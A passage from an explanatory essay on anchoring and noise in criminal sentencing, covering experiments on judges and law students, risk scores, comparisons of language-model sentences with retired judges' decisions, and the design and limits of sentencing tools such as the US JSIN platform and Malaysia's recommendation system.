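Some of this work suggested that the first number has more influence on the sentence. If so, it would matter whether a judge sees a machine's estimate before or after the lawyers speak. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this on 475 German law students, a much larger sample. The students read a manslaughter file in which a man finds his partner kissing someone in a bar and kills him by hitting him with a bottle. The researchers varied the sentence each side demanded and the order of the demands. The figures below are in months.

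| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands made no detectable difference. With the prosecution first, raising its demand by 48 months added 13.4 months to the average sentence, an anchoring index of 0.28. Lowering the defence demand by 48 months reduced it by 18.2 months, an index of 0.38. The students could turn back to the earlier demand, which might have hidden an effect of order, but judges also have both demands in their notes. The finding does not show whether it helps a judge to settle on her own figure before she sees anyone else's.

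In the top and bottom rows, the two demands have the same midpoint, 90 months, and the average sentences are similar. But the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual sentences vary, was 14 to 21 months when the demands were close together and 28 to 31 months when they were far apart. Some students seem to have followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than splitting the difference. If two sentencing calculators gave conflicting answers, judges might also divide between them, which would make their sentences less consistent.

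### After a murder case

Anchoring is harder to detect in real cases because courts do not randomly assign the numbers that judges see. In German and Spanish court files, sentences rise with prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors also demand more in more serious cases.

Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, avoided this problem by studying how one defendant's sentence affected another's. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, first-degree murder carries at least 20 years. Srinivasan compared judges who had just sentenced a murderer with judges in the same courthouse who had not, using 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges imposed between 2011 and 2022. The comparison adjusted for the class of the charge and the defendant's age, race and gender. In the ten days after a murder sentence, the judge's sentences for other defendants were 97 days longer than expected. That is 13 percent of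 the average sentence of 756 days, counting sentences without prison as zero. Over the following 90 days the excess fell to 37 days.

Srinivasan calls this effect "anchoring-like" and does not claim that the number of years caused it. A judge who sentences a murderer has also seen the evidence, and may come away angry, frightened or convinced that violent crime is rising. Judges might also postpone difficult cases until the murder case is over, and they did sentence slightly more defendants on serious charges in those ten days. The analysis adjusts for the charge but cannot adjust for differences that the records omit.

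Another reason to doubt that the number alone lengthened sentences is that the increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer. A number by itself should affect everyone's sentence in much the same way, so judges were probably also responding to a resemblance between the defendant and the murderer. The study is good evidence that something irrelevant to a defendant's case can lengthen the sentence, but weaker evidence that anchoring is the reason.

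### Numbers from machines

Risk scores can act as anchors too. In a 2019 online experiment, researchers recruited people through a site for small paid tasks and showed them 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with altered COMPAS scores. One group saw scores three points too low and the other three points too high, within the limits of the scale. When the participants rated the defendants, the first group's ratings averaged 3.88 and the second group's averaged 5.96. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' ratings divided by the difference between the scores they saw. Those scores differed by at most six points, so the index was at least 0.35. The researchers calculated an average index of 0.57 across the 40 defendants.

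In another version of the experiment, seeing genuine scores did not make people more accurate, even though false scores had greatly shifted predictions. COMPAS alone correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 65 percent of the time. People who did not see its scores were right 54 percent of the time, and people who did were right 51 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

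In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give more weight to an algorithm's estimate than to a person's. They recruited 1,019 Americans who had worked in policing or law. Most were lawyers, paralegals or police, and fewer than 3 percent were judges. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would commit another felony within two years, saw another estimate and could then revise their own. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers kept the advice the same and randomly attributed it to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the participant.

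Participants gave the algorithm's advice 6 percent more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 percent more than the survey's. Most participants (79 percent) gave the advice a weight below one half, meaning they relied more on their own judgment. Their opinions of algorithms predicted their behaviour poorly. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing a forecast to match the algorithm's exactly.

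The algorithm lost its advantage when the question was about punishment. Participants read about a first offender who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and an adviser recommended two years. Participants stayed closer to this recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than from an algorithm or a judge. The algorithm and the judge had about the same influence. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that leniency is more persuasive when it comes from the side opposing the defendant. They ran the survey in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

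More recent evidence comes from Japan, where members of the public sit with professional judges in some criminal trials and help decide the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments run in December 2023 with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. The analysis covered the 787 and 860 who correctly answered questions about the case. Each participant read about a killing within a family and learned that a judge and an AI disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. The participant then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

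Whether the AI or the judge recommended prison made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people to prefer the judge when the case called for sympathy, as when a woman killed a husband who beat her, but found no such preference. Sympathetic facts lowered the average answer from 5.2 to 3.4 in one experiment and from 6.0 to 3.6 in the other. Watamura and colleagues interpret the lack of difference between advisers as equal deference to AI and judge. But no group decided without advice, so participants could also have ignored both advisers equally. Participants also chose between two kinds of sentence and never saw a number of months, so the experiments provide little evidence about anchoring.

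On this evidence, a machine's number shifts forecasts of reoffending slightly more than a judge's number does, and shifts sentences by about the same amount. The machine can have more influence in practice because a calculator can give every judge a number in every case, whereas an experienced colleague advises only occasionally. When a prosecutor names a figure, the defence can name another, which in the manslaughter experiment had at least as strong an effect in the opposite direction. A machine's estimate may go unanswered if the defence has no figure of its own.

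### When a judge ought to move

Moving towards a suggested number is not always a mistake, because good advice deserves weight. A prosecutor, for example, has read the file and seen many similar cases. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that their students may have treated the two lawyers' demands as useful evidence. An anchoring index of 0.3 might therefore be too high, too low or about right, and the index alone is not enough to tell which.

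To separate learning from anchoring, an experiment must vary both how high the number is and how informative it is, while keeping the case the same. Suppose four groups of judges sentence Harris. Two groups see a figure of 2 or 10 months that they know came from dice, and two see the same figures from a calculator with a good record. If the dice groups average 3 and 5 months, their index is 0.25, and all of it is anchoring because a dice roll contains no information about the case. If the calculator groups average 3 and 7 months, their index is 0.5, and the additional 0.25 appears to be learning. A fifth group that sees no number would show whether the low or the high figure shifted sentences more.

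Even the additional 0.25 might not all reflect learning. A judge who takes a number seriously may search harder for facts that support it, which would also increase anchoring. A stricter test would give all judges the same calculator but tell some that its answer is based on a thousand close matches and others that it is based on five loose ones. If judges are learning from the number, those in the second group should shift their sentences much less. If they shift just as far, the number is influencing them regardless of how reliable it is.

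Glöckner and Englich (2015) ran an experiment close to the simpler design. Bystranowski and colleagues report that the gap between sentences after high and low numbers was 1.49 standard deviations when the number was relevant to the case and 0.74 when it was irrelevant. Imhoff and Nickolaus describe the same research as showing no effect from clearly irrelevant numbers. Each comparison included only 44 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but in both accounts relevant numbers had a larger effect, as one would expect if people were partly learning from them.

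In the rape case, however, a prosecutor's demand shifted the sentences of judges and prosecutors with experience of criminal law about as much as those of colleagues without it. This suggests that people don't adjust their sentences only because they learn something from the number. Someone who sentences shoplifters or drug users every week already knows the usual sentence and has less to learn from a stranger's figure than a beginner does, so learning alone should shift specialists less.

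## When consistency is an improvement

Judges who see the same number tend to move towards it, so their sentences become more alike. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the sentences differed and on how good the number is.

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses a bathroom scale to distinguish two kinds of error. The scale is biased if its readings are too high or too low on average, and noisy if its readings vary when the same person steps on it several times in a row. In sentencing, bias is the average error, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts. Noise is easier to detect. If ten judges read Harris's file and their sentences range from a fine to six months in prison, most of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If all ten give him three months, they may be right or share a mistake.

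A disparity between sentences is unwarranted when no legally relevant difference between the cases explains it. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* points out that differences between judges' sentences are not automatically unwarranted. One judge's sentences may be longer because her cases were more serious.

### How much judges differ

*Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book by Kahneman and his co-authors, divides noise into three parts. **Level noise** is variation in judges' average severity, as when one judge gives everybody a month more than her colleagues would. **Pattern noise** comes from differences in how judges weigh particular facts. A judge whose sentences are average overall might be unusually hard on people who, like Harris, have missed a court date. **Occasion noise** is variation within one judge, who might fine Harris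 on Monday but jail him on Friday.

The most direct way to measure noise is to give many judges the same case. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in and around New York sentenced defendants based on real presentence reports with the names changed. In 16 of the 20 cases chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. In the most serious case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years. Parole would have narrowed that gap, since the earliest possible release would have come after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months. Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, which points to pattern or occasion noise more than level noise.

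*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analyses the sentences that 208 federal judges gave in 16 invented cases of bank robbery and fraud, each described by seven facts. The variation in prison time breaks down as follows.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Judges' average severity (level noise) | 21% |
| Judges' different weighting of particular facts (pattern noise) | 23% |
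| Everything else, including occasion noise | 11% |

The average prison term was seven years, and the published figures imply that a judge's own average typically differed from it by about two years and eight months. Half of the pattern noise arose because judges disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. A majority of judges agreed on the main purpose of the punishment in only three of the 16 cases.

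A judge in court would have far more than seven facts, and Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might have reduced the disagreement. *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, adds that a case on paper leaves out the effect of advocacy. But the judges in the 1974 experiment had full presentence reports and still disagreed widely.

Studies of real cases usually rely on courts that assign cases to judges at random, so that each judge should receive a similar mix. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by 17 percent, or 4.9 months, just before the sentencing guidelines took effect, and by 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in the guidelines' early years. Using data on almost 400,000 defendants, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) found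 that disparities between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory in 2005. But comparing averages captures little except level noise, the differences in judges' overall severity, because a judge who is hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits.

The reverse mistake is to treat differences between judges' averages as a measure of how often they disagree. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, point out that two asylum judges who each grant half of their applications might agree about every case or about none. They reanalysed US asylum applications filed between 2007 and 2014, from a system that earlier researchers had described as a roulette. They compared each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same cases, and found limited disparity and substantial potential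 agreement.

A study of bail in Houston suggests much less agreement. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release people without requiring money up front. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. The paper describes 55 percent as close to random guessing, but a coin toss is a doubtful benchmark because magistrates refused this kind of release in 82.5 percent of cases. Two magistrates who each refused at random at that rate would agree 71 percent of the time. The 55 percent figure must reflect large differences in how often individual magistrates refuse, or the way the researchers selected cases. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is better evidence of inconsistency, since it shows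 that the result depended partly on which magistrate a defendant got.

Occasion noise is the hardest component to measure, because a judge normally decides a real case only once. Kahneman and his co-authors describe the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on judges as modest but detectable. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a study of Israeli parole boards that reported a much larger effect. The chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 percent after a food break to nearly zero before the next one, but critics object that the boards did not hear cases in random order. The longer sentences that Srinivasan found in the days after a murder case may also reflect occasion noise.

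### Trading scattered errors for a shared one

Suppose three judges would give the same defendant 12, 24 and 36 months, and that 24 is right. The variance is the average squared distance of the sentences from their own mean, which is (12² + 0² + 12²) / 3 = 96. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the right sentence, and the two are related:

mean squared error = variance + (mean sentence − right sentence)²

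Without a tool, the mean sentence is right and both figures are 96. Now suppose each judge sees an estimate and moves halfway towards it (a weight of advice of 0.5).

| Estimate | Sentences (months) | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 24, 36 | 24 | 96 | 96 |
| 24 | 18, 24, 30 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 36 | 24, 30, 36 | 30 | 24 | 60 |
| 48 | 30, 36, 42 | 36 | 24 | 168 |

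All three estimates reduce the variance to 24, so a court that measured only consistency would rate them equally. With an estimate of 36, every sentence gets longer or stays the same. The mean squared error still falls to 60, but two in three defendants now get too long a sentence, up from one in three. With an estimate of 48, the error rises to 168, so the court would have done better without the tool.

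If the estimate is wrong by e months, moving halfway toward it shifts the mean by e/2, so the mean squared error is 24 + (e/2)². This reaches the break-even point of 96 when e² = 288, or when e is about 17 months. The estimate improves the sentences overall only if it is wrong by less than this.

The limit depends on how heavily judges rely on the tool. For any weight of advice w, the break-even error satisfies:

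e² = 96 × (2 − w) / w

If judges give the estimate a weight of 0.3, it can be wrong by about 23 months before it does harm, compared with about 10 months if they adopt it outright. The calculation assumes that the judges are right on average. If every judge is too harsh, an estimate that is too low could help by lowering their sentences.

The tool also shrinks differences that ought to exist. Suppose two defendants are alike except that one has entered drug treatment, and the right sentences are 12 months for that defendant and 24 for the other. If the database doesn't record treatment, the tool estimates 24 months for both. A judge who would have sentenced both correctly, but moves halfway to the estimate, gives them 18 and 24 months. The gap falls by half, from 12 months to 6, just as the disagreements between judges do.

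Scattered errors are relatively easy to see. A defendant who gets 36 months where others get 12 or 24 can point to those cases on appeal. But when judges have all seen an estimate of 48 months, 36 months is the average sentence, and comparison with other cases will make it look sound. Auerbach and Sobel note that comparing officials with their peers cannot catch a fault they all share. An appeal court can still find that a sentence is wrong in principle, but no unusual sentence will alert it to the problem, and its own judges may be looking at the same estimate.

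Sentences can become harsher or more lenient as they become more consistent. Figures from Anderson and colleagues imply that the average federal sentence rose from about 29 to 35 months as the gap between judges narrowed, though new mandatory minimums for drug offences may account for much of the rise. Law360 reports that in Oklahoma City both the spread and the average sentence fell after the guidelines became advisory. Reported gains in consistency, such as those from Shanghai's courts, therefore do not show whether the sentences improved. Simulated gains from bail algorithms are more informative because they are measured in missed court dates or arrests.

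### Language models and retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is a University of Haifa study that Oren Gazal presented in Hamburg in May. It compares the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave. The researchers prompted the models with the question alone, with examples, or with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

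An earlier pilot, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), compared AI models' sentences with those of real courts. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', were similar in severity, and were consistent between runs and between models. The pilot's dataset, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv* (Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, 2024), dates from October 2024, so the models were older than those in use now.

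In the study of retired judges, the researchers also conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, they used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models were closer to it than the judges were. They argue that a model that beats the judges by this standard is "closer to any plausible ground truth".

That doesn't follow, because the benchmark favours any system that reproduces averages. The three judges who gave 12, 24 and 36 months have an average of 24, and they are 8 months away from it on average. A program that prints "30 months" whatever the file contains is only 6 months away, so it would score better than they do. If the right sentence is 12 months, the judge who gave it would still count as one of the two least accurate. The program would be 18 months too high every time, for a mean squared error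 of 324, against 240 for the judges. The program has the smaller error only if the right sentence is above 19 months.

The researchers' argument has some merit, however. A system that always gave the judges' average sentence would have a smaller mean squared error than the judges, whatever the right sentence was, because it would have the same bias but none of the noise. The result is therefore decent evidence that models can reproduce the middle of judicial opinion in two cases, but it provides little evidence about whether the middle is right. Two cases are also too few to show whether the models change a sentence by the right amount when the facts change.

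Comparing one model's consistency with that of 123 judges is also somewhat uneven, because repeated answers from one model resemble one judge deciding the same case on several days, while the 123 judges each have their own views. Different models can also disagree in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this on school essays, where the most lenient model averaged 30 points above human markers on a 1,000-point scale and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Correlations with human marks did not reveal these gaps, because a marker who takes 189 points off every essay still ranks them in the same order. If courts chose different models, a defendant's sentence might depend on which model the court used instead of which judge heard the case.

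Models can also share a leaning. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, another Haifa pilot, compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56 to 68 percent of cases, and all three leaned towards rehabilitation. That leaning may be an error, or the human decisions may have been too strict. A court that saw only how well the models agreed with each other would have no reason to ask which was true.

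### Equal treatment and individual justice

The case for consistency starts from equal treatment. If two people did the same thing and have the same history, having different judges is a poor reason for one to spend two more years in prison. Consistency also makes the law predictable, and someone deciding whether to plead guilty needs to know roughly what sentence to expect. Judge Marvin Frankel, whose committee organised the 1974 experiment, complained that federal defendants usually could not tell whether they would get probation or years in prison.

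Defenders of discretion answer that no two cases are really the same. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) notes that inconsistent sentences may come from judges tailoring punishment to the person, or from judges considering things they should ignore. Statistics on past sentences often cannot separate the two. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues found that for about 18 percent of cases, no simple rule consistent with the magistrate's other decisions could predict the outcome. They read the court papers in 100 of these cases and could explain every one. Some contained mistakes on the form, some depended on records from other counties, and others depended on details missing from the data. For instance, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but only the man whose attack was much less violent was released without having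 to pay.

Supporters of consistency can accept all of this and still object to noise. If the violence of an attack matters, it should matter to every magistrate. The judges in the 1974 experiment read identical reports, so individual circumstances cannot explain why they disagreed.

A better defence of that disagreement is that judges hold different values. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that a strict judge and a lenient one may prefer different mistakes. The strict judge jails more people who would have done no harm and the lenient judge releases more who go on to offend, but neither is irrational. The obvious reply is that a defendant's fate shouldn't depend on which judge's values happen to apply, and that a legislature or sentencing commission should settle the question in public. Averaging past sentences also settles it, at whatever balance earlier judges happened to strike, but nobody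 has to defend that choice.

Judges may sometimes depart from the rules deliberately. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked OpenAI's GPT-5 which state's law should govern a traffic accident, a question 61 US federal judges had already answered. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran argue that where the law sets a flexible standard, apparent inconsistency may be an effort to avoid an unjust result, so they do not take the gap as proof that judges are careless. However, the judges in that experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party, so it is unclear whom any such effort was meant to help.

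Variation also allows the law to develop. A new view of addiction or domestic violence usually begins with a few judges whose sentences look like outliers. Shimonov (2026), in *The Future*, fears that judges who see a statistical norm will follow it to avoid reversal on appeal, until their discretion becomes a formality. Her example is an Israeli law that lets a judge excuse someone from returning money when repayment would be unjust.

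Advocates of consistency reply that change should come through reasoned departures that higher courts can review, and that much of the noise in the 1974 and 1981 experiments did not come from such departures. But estimates built from past sentences can slow even a change that every judge supports. Suppose judges come to believe that an offence deserves 12 months, while the database average is 24. If they always sentence halfway between 12 months and the average, they give 18 months in the first year. If the database keeps only the latest year's sentences, they give 15 the next year and 13.5 the year after. With a database that averages ten years of sentences, the change would take longer, and throughout that time the tool's figures would show judges in close agreement.

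## Sentencing calculators and statistics on past sentences

A judge who sees the average sentence in similar cases needs to know which cases went into it. American lawyers have argued about this since autumn 2021, when the U.S. Sentencing Commission launched its Judiciary Sentencing Information platform (JSIN). JSIN gives federal judges statistics on past sentences. A system that Malaysian courts began using in 2020 goes further and recommends a sentence.

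### What JSIN shows

The user selects a guideline, such as the one for robbery, and clicks on the cell in the sentencing table for an offence level and criminal history category. For the bank robber in the Commission's example, these are level 27 and category II. In drug trafficking cases, the user must also select the main drug. JSIN then finds everyone in that cell who was sentenced under that guideline anywhere in the country during the last five full fiscal years. It displays how their sentences compared with the guideline range, what share went to prison, and the average and median prison terms. If fewer than three of them went to prison, it displays no statistics.

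The U.S. Sentencing Commission tells judges to use these figures only after calculating the guideline range, when they weigh the factors in the statute. It does not recommend the average as a sentence and takes no position on how much weight, "if any", judges should give it.

The instruction puts the guideline first, but this may do little to limit the influence of the second number. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's manslaughter experiment, the order of the two lawyers' demands made no detectable difference.

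According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), more than 16,000 users consulted JSIN nearly 5,000 times a month that year. That is almost 60,000 visits in a year with about 66,000 original sentencings, but JSIN is open to the public, and nobody knows how many of the visitors were judges.

### Who is missing from the average

JSIN's default averages leave out everyone who did not go to prison. A blog post from the day of the launch, *USSC releases interesting (but problematic?) new JSIN platform providing data on sentencing*, illustrates the effect. If 94 people get an average of 50 months in prison and another 6 get probation, the average for all 100 is (94 × 50 + 6 × 0) / 100 = 47 months, but JSIN shows 50.

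The difference can be much larger where probation is common. *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a 2021 article by the law firm Carlton Fields, looked up tax evasion at level 17 for people in the lowest criminal history category. JSIN gave a median of 18 months. Including probation sentences from the Commission's full dataset lowered the median to 12 months.

The article also charts one cell in which probation was the most common sentence, at almost 23 percent. Half of the remaining 77 percent got the median prison term or less. With probation included, about 61 percent of everyone in the cell got that much or less. A judge who chooses the median prison term to be typical will therefore be harsher than most of her colleagues were.

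Even so, JSIN does not necessarily lengthen sentences. The guideline range for the tax evaders is 24–30 months, so a judge who usually follows the guideline might go lower after seeing even the median of 18. The omission matters because she might have gone lower still if she had seen a complete figure.

The Commission justifies the default by saying that prison terms are the right comparison for a judge who has already decided on prison, as judges do in most federal cases. Judge Charles Breyer, then the Commission's acting chair, defended the tool more broadly. After a newspaper column warned that the tool might lead to longer sentences, Breyer replied in *Column misunderstands limited purpose of sentencing tool* (2021) that the critic had misunderstood the tool's "limited nature and purpose".

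The Commission's reason works for a defendant who would clearly go to prison, but less well for one on the borderline. The prison sentences in a cell probably cover most of its serious cases, so a defendant who only just deserves prison should usually get less than their average.

JSIN now has a "Sentence Length" option, which adds an average and a median that count probation as zero months. The U.S. Sentencing Commission suggests using it for cells where many people avoided prison. The Commission already counts probation as zero when it calculates average sentences for its general statistics. In JSIN, however, the user has to select the option, and a judge in a hurry may not do so.

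JSIN also leaves out people who got a shorter sentence because they helped prosecutors with a case against someone else. The Commission's guide to the tool gives no reason for this, but it is probably because these sentences reward assistance and so are a poor measure of what the offence deserves. If 20 cooperators with an average sentence of 20 months were added to the 100 people in the blog's example, the average would fall from 47 months to (100 × 47 + 20 × 20) / 120 = 42.5 months.

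Carlton Fields objects that some defendants plead guilty and want to cooperate but know nothing useful, and that it may be fair to compare them with cooperators. This objection is weaker than the one about probation, because cooperators got shorter sentences for help that these defendants did not give. A defendant who could receive either prison or probation does need to know how often judges chose probation.

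Mandatory minimums create the opposite problem, because JSIN includes sentences the judge had no power to reduce. The blog post gives the example of a first offender with a range of 97–121 months and a statutory minimum of 120. A judge who thinks 97 months is enough must still impose 120, and in the data it looks as if the judge chose a sentence near the top of the range. JSIN can now separate out the minimums for certain gun crimes and for aggravated identity theft, which judges must add to another sentence. Ordinary minimums like the one in the example still affect the averages.

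Some of the Commission's other choices lower the figures. JSIN counts a life sentence as 470 months. It counts a sentence of time served as one day if the person was in and out of custody before sentencing.

Another problem, raised in an anonymous comment under the blog post *Sentencing Commission trying to pull a fast one on district judges* (2021), is that JSIN does not show how widely sentences vary. An average of 50 months could come from sentences that nearly all fall between 45 and 55 months, or from sentences ranging from one day to 240 months. In the first case, the average is good evidence that judges share a view of the offence. In the second, they may not share a view, or the cell may contain very different crimes, so the average deserves less weight.

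### A randomised pilot

The best evidence on whether JSIN changes sentences should come from a pilot by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. The Center chose some of the 94 federal districts and randomly assigned each to a pilot or control group. On 27 March 2023, probation officers in the pilot districts began to include JSIN data in the presentence report, which already proposes a guideline range. They were to do so for two years, while officers in the control districts left the data out. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) lists 31 pilot districts. The Center also planned to survey and interview judges, probation officers and lawyers.

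The Federal Judicial Center does not appear to have published any results from its evaluation. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as ongoing. The Criminal Law Committee, for which the Center is doing the work, did not mention the evaluation in its March 2026 report to the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the courts' policy-making body.

Random assignment should make the two groups of districts similar on average, so if their sentences diverge after March 2023 by more than chance would explain, the JSIN data are the likely cause. But with only 31 districts in the pilot group, and large differences between districts, a small effect could be hard to distinguish from chance even across thousands of cases.

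Judges in the control districts could also look up JSIN for themselves, so the pilot would understate the effect of the data on a judge who would otherwise never have seen them. If seeing the data shortens a sentence by 4 months, and judges see them in 90 percent of pilot cases and 30 percent of control cases, the two groups will differ by only 4 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 2.4 months. The pilot would still measure the effect of putting the data in every report, which is what a court administrator needs to know.

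The Center mainly asks whether JSIN reduces disparities in sentencing. Even if it does, the sentences may not have improved, because judges can move together towards a poor number. Other comparisons could show more about whether judges rely on JSIN. If they do, districts that used to be harsher or more lenient than the national average should move towards it.

The pilot could also test the complaint about missing cases. If the reports showed JSIN's default figures and judges followed them, sentences in the pilot districts should have become longer, or probation rarer, mainly in the cells where probation had been common. If nothing changed in those cells, the critics would be wrong about how the statistics affect judges, though their criticism of the statistics themselves would still hold.

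### Malaysia's recommended sentences

The Malaysian judiciary developed its system with the company Sarawak Information Systems. A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah on Borneo, first used it in February 2020 for drug cases. The developers trained it on sentences from 2014 to 2019. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the system's inputs include nationality, marital status, age, occupation, criminal record and the quantity of drugs.

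The developers removed race from the data, but other inputs can partly stand in for it. Suppose past judges gave one ethnic group sentences 2 months longer than everyone else's for the same offence, and 80 percent of this group are labourers, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. If the group makes up half of the people sentenced, labourers' past sentences will be 1.2 months longer on average than other people's. A system that uses occupation will reproduce that difference. The gap between the ethnic group and everyone else falls from 2 months to about 0.7 in the system's recommendations, but labourers outside the group also get longer recommendations.

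In July 2021 the Federal Court's chief registrar announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, which includes Kuala Lumpur, would adopt the system in phases. The expansion seems to have been slow. In June 2025 the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* described it as gradual. That December the Malay Mail reported that the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, had said the judiciary was still exploring the use of AI for sentencing on the peninsula. The peninsular version bases its recommendations on cases in Sabah and Sarawak, so it could make sentences in Kuala Lumpur more consistent with those in the two Borneo states without making them more consistent with past sentences in Kuala Lumpur.

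Three cases give some idea of how courts have used the system.

| Case | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis (Kota Kinabalu, 2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced |
| Adrian Kheung (Kuala Lumpur, 2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | – |
| Sukerdi (Sandakan, 2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

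In the Denis case, the magistrate imposed more than the recommended sentence to deter other offenders. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why, so its decision does not show what it thought of the recommendation. In the Sukerdi case, the defendant argued on appeal that the recommended 10 months was excessive. The High Court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. That supports the sentence but does not establish that the magistrate would have chosen 10 months unaided.

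The departures do not prove that the magistrates decided independently either, since a magistrate first inclined to give Denis 18 months would have moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation by imposing 12.

In the two drug cases, the system recommended the same sentence even though Sukerdi had seven times as much methamphetamine as Denis. There may be a good reason, since both amounts are tiny and the men's criminal records may have differed. But a magistrate who sees only "10 months" cannot tell whether the quantity affected the recommendation.

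The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it examined. This figure has the weaknesses of all agreement rates, and it would be imprecise if the sample was small. If judges followed the system in 10 out of 30 cases, for example, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. Reported cases may also be unrepresentative, since a magistrate has more reason to write about departing from a recommendation than about accepting one.

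These cases show that magistrates sometimes depart from the system's recommendations in both drug and assault cases, and that at least one appeal court has upheld a sentence that matched its recommendation. There are too few of them to show how much the system changes sentences on average. To measure that, the courts would need something like the American pilot, or records of the sentences magistrates intended to impose before they saw a recommendation.

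The University of Sydney is studying what Malaysian judges and magistrates think of the system. Their views may not show how much they rely on it, since people's opinions of algorithms predicted their behaviour poorly in the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues. Unfamiliarity with the system is another concern. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* describes the unease of Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, when a court used the tool to sentence his client before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it. As of July 2026, Malaysia did not require AI training for its courts or defence lawyers, which makes it harder for a defendant to contest a recommendation.

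### Facts the record lacks

The Malaysian Chief Justice gave two examples of people for whom a judge might need to look beyond the system's suggestion: a thief facing an eleventh charge and someone who steals to feed a hungry baby. The first example is not very convincing, because the offender's criminal record is already one of the system's inputs. The second is better, since none of the listed inputs covers the baby.

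A judge who tries to correct for a fact missing from the data can overcorrect. Suppose courts usually give 12 months for a certain theft but 6 if the thief was stealing food for a child, and half of past cases involved that motive. A database that does not record motive shows an average of 9 months. A judge might take 9 months as the normal sentence, subtract the usual 6 for the motive, and impose 3. That is half of what earlier judges gave in such cases, because the average already included half of the discount. If the thief had no such motive, a judge who followed the average would give 9 months where others gave 12.

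To adjust correctly, the judge would need to know how many of the past cases involved a hungry child. The database does not record this, so she could find out only by reading a sample of the judgments.

Broad categories also hide facts. The bank robber in the Commission's example reached level 27 partly by brandishing a toy gun and directing a minor. Another robber, acting alone, could take the same amount from a bank, brandish a real gun and injure a cashier. Under the robbery guideline, he would also reach level 27 (20 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 30, less 3 for a timely guilty plea). If the two men have similar criminal records, JSIN gives the same average for both. A judge may reasonably disagree with the guidelines that the two crimes are equally serious overall, but JSIN cannot show her how other judges sentenced robbers who hurt someone.

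### When old estimates shape new data

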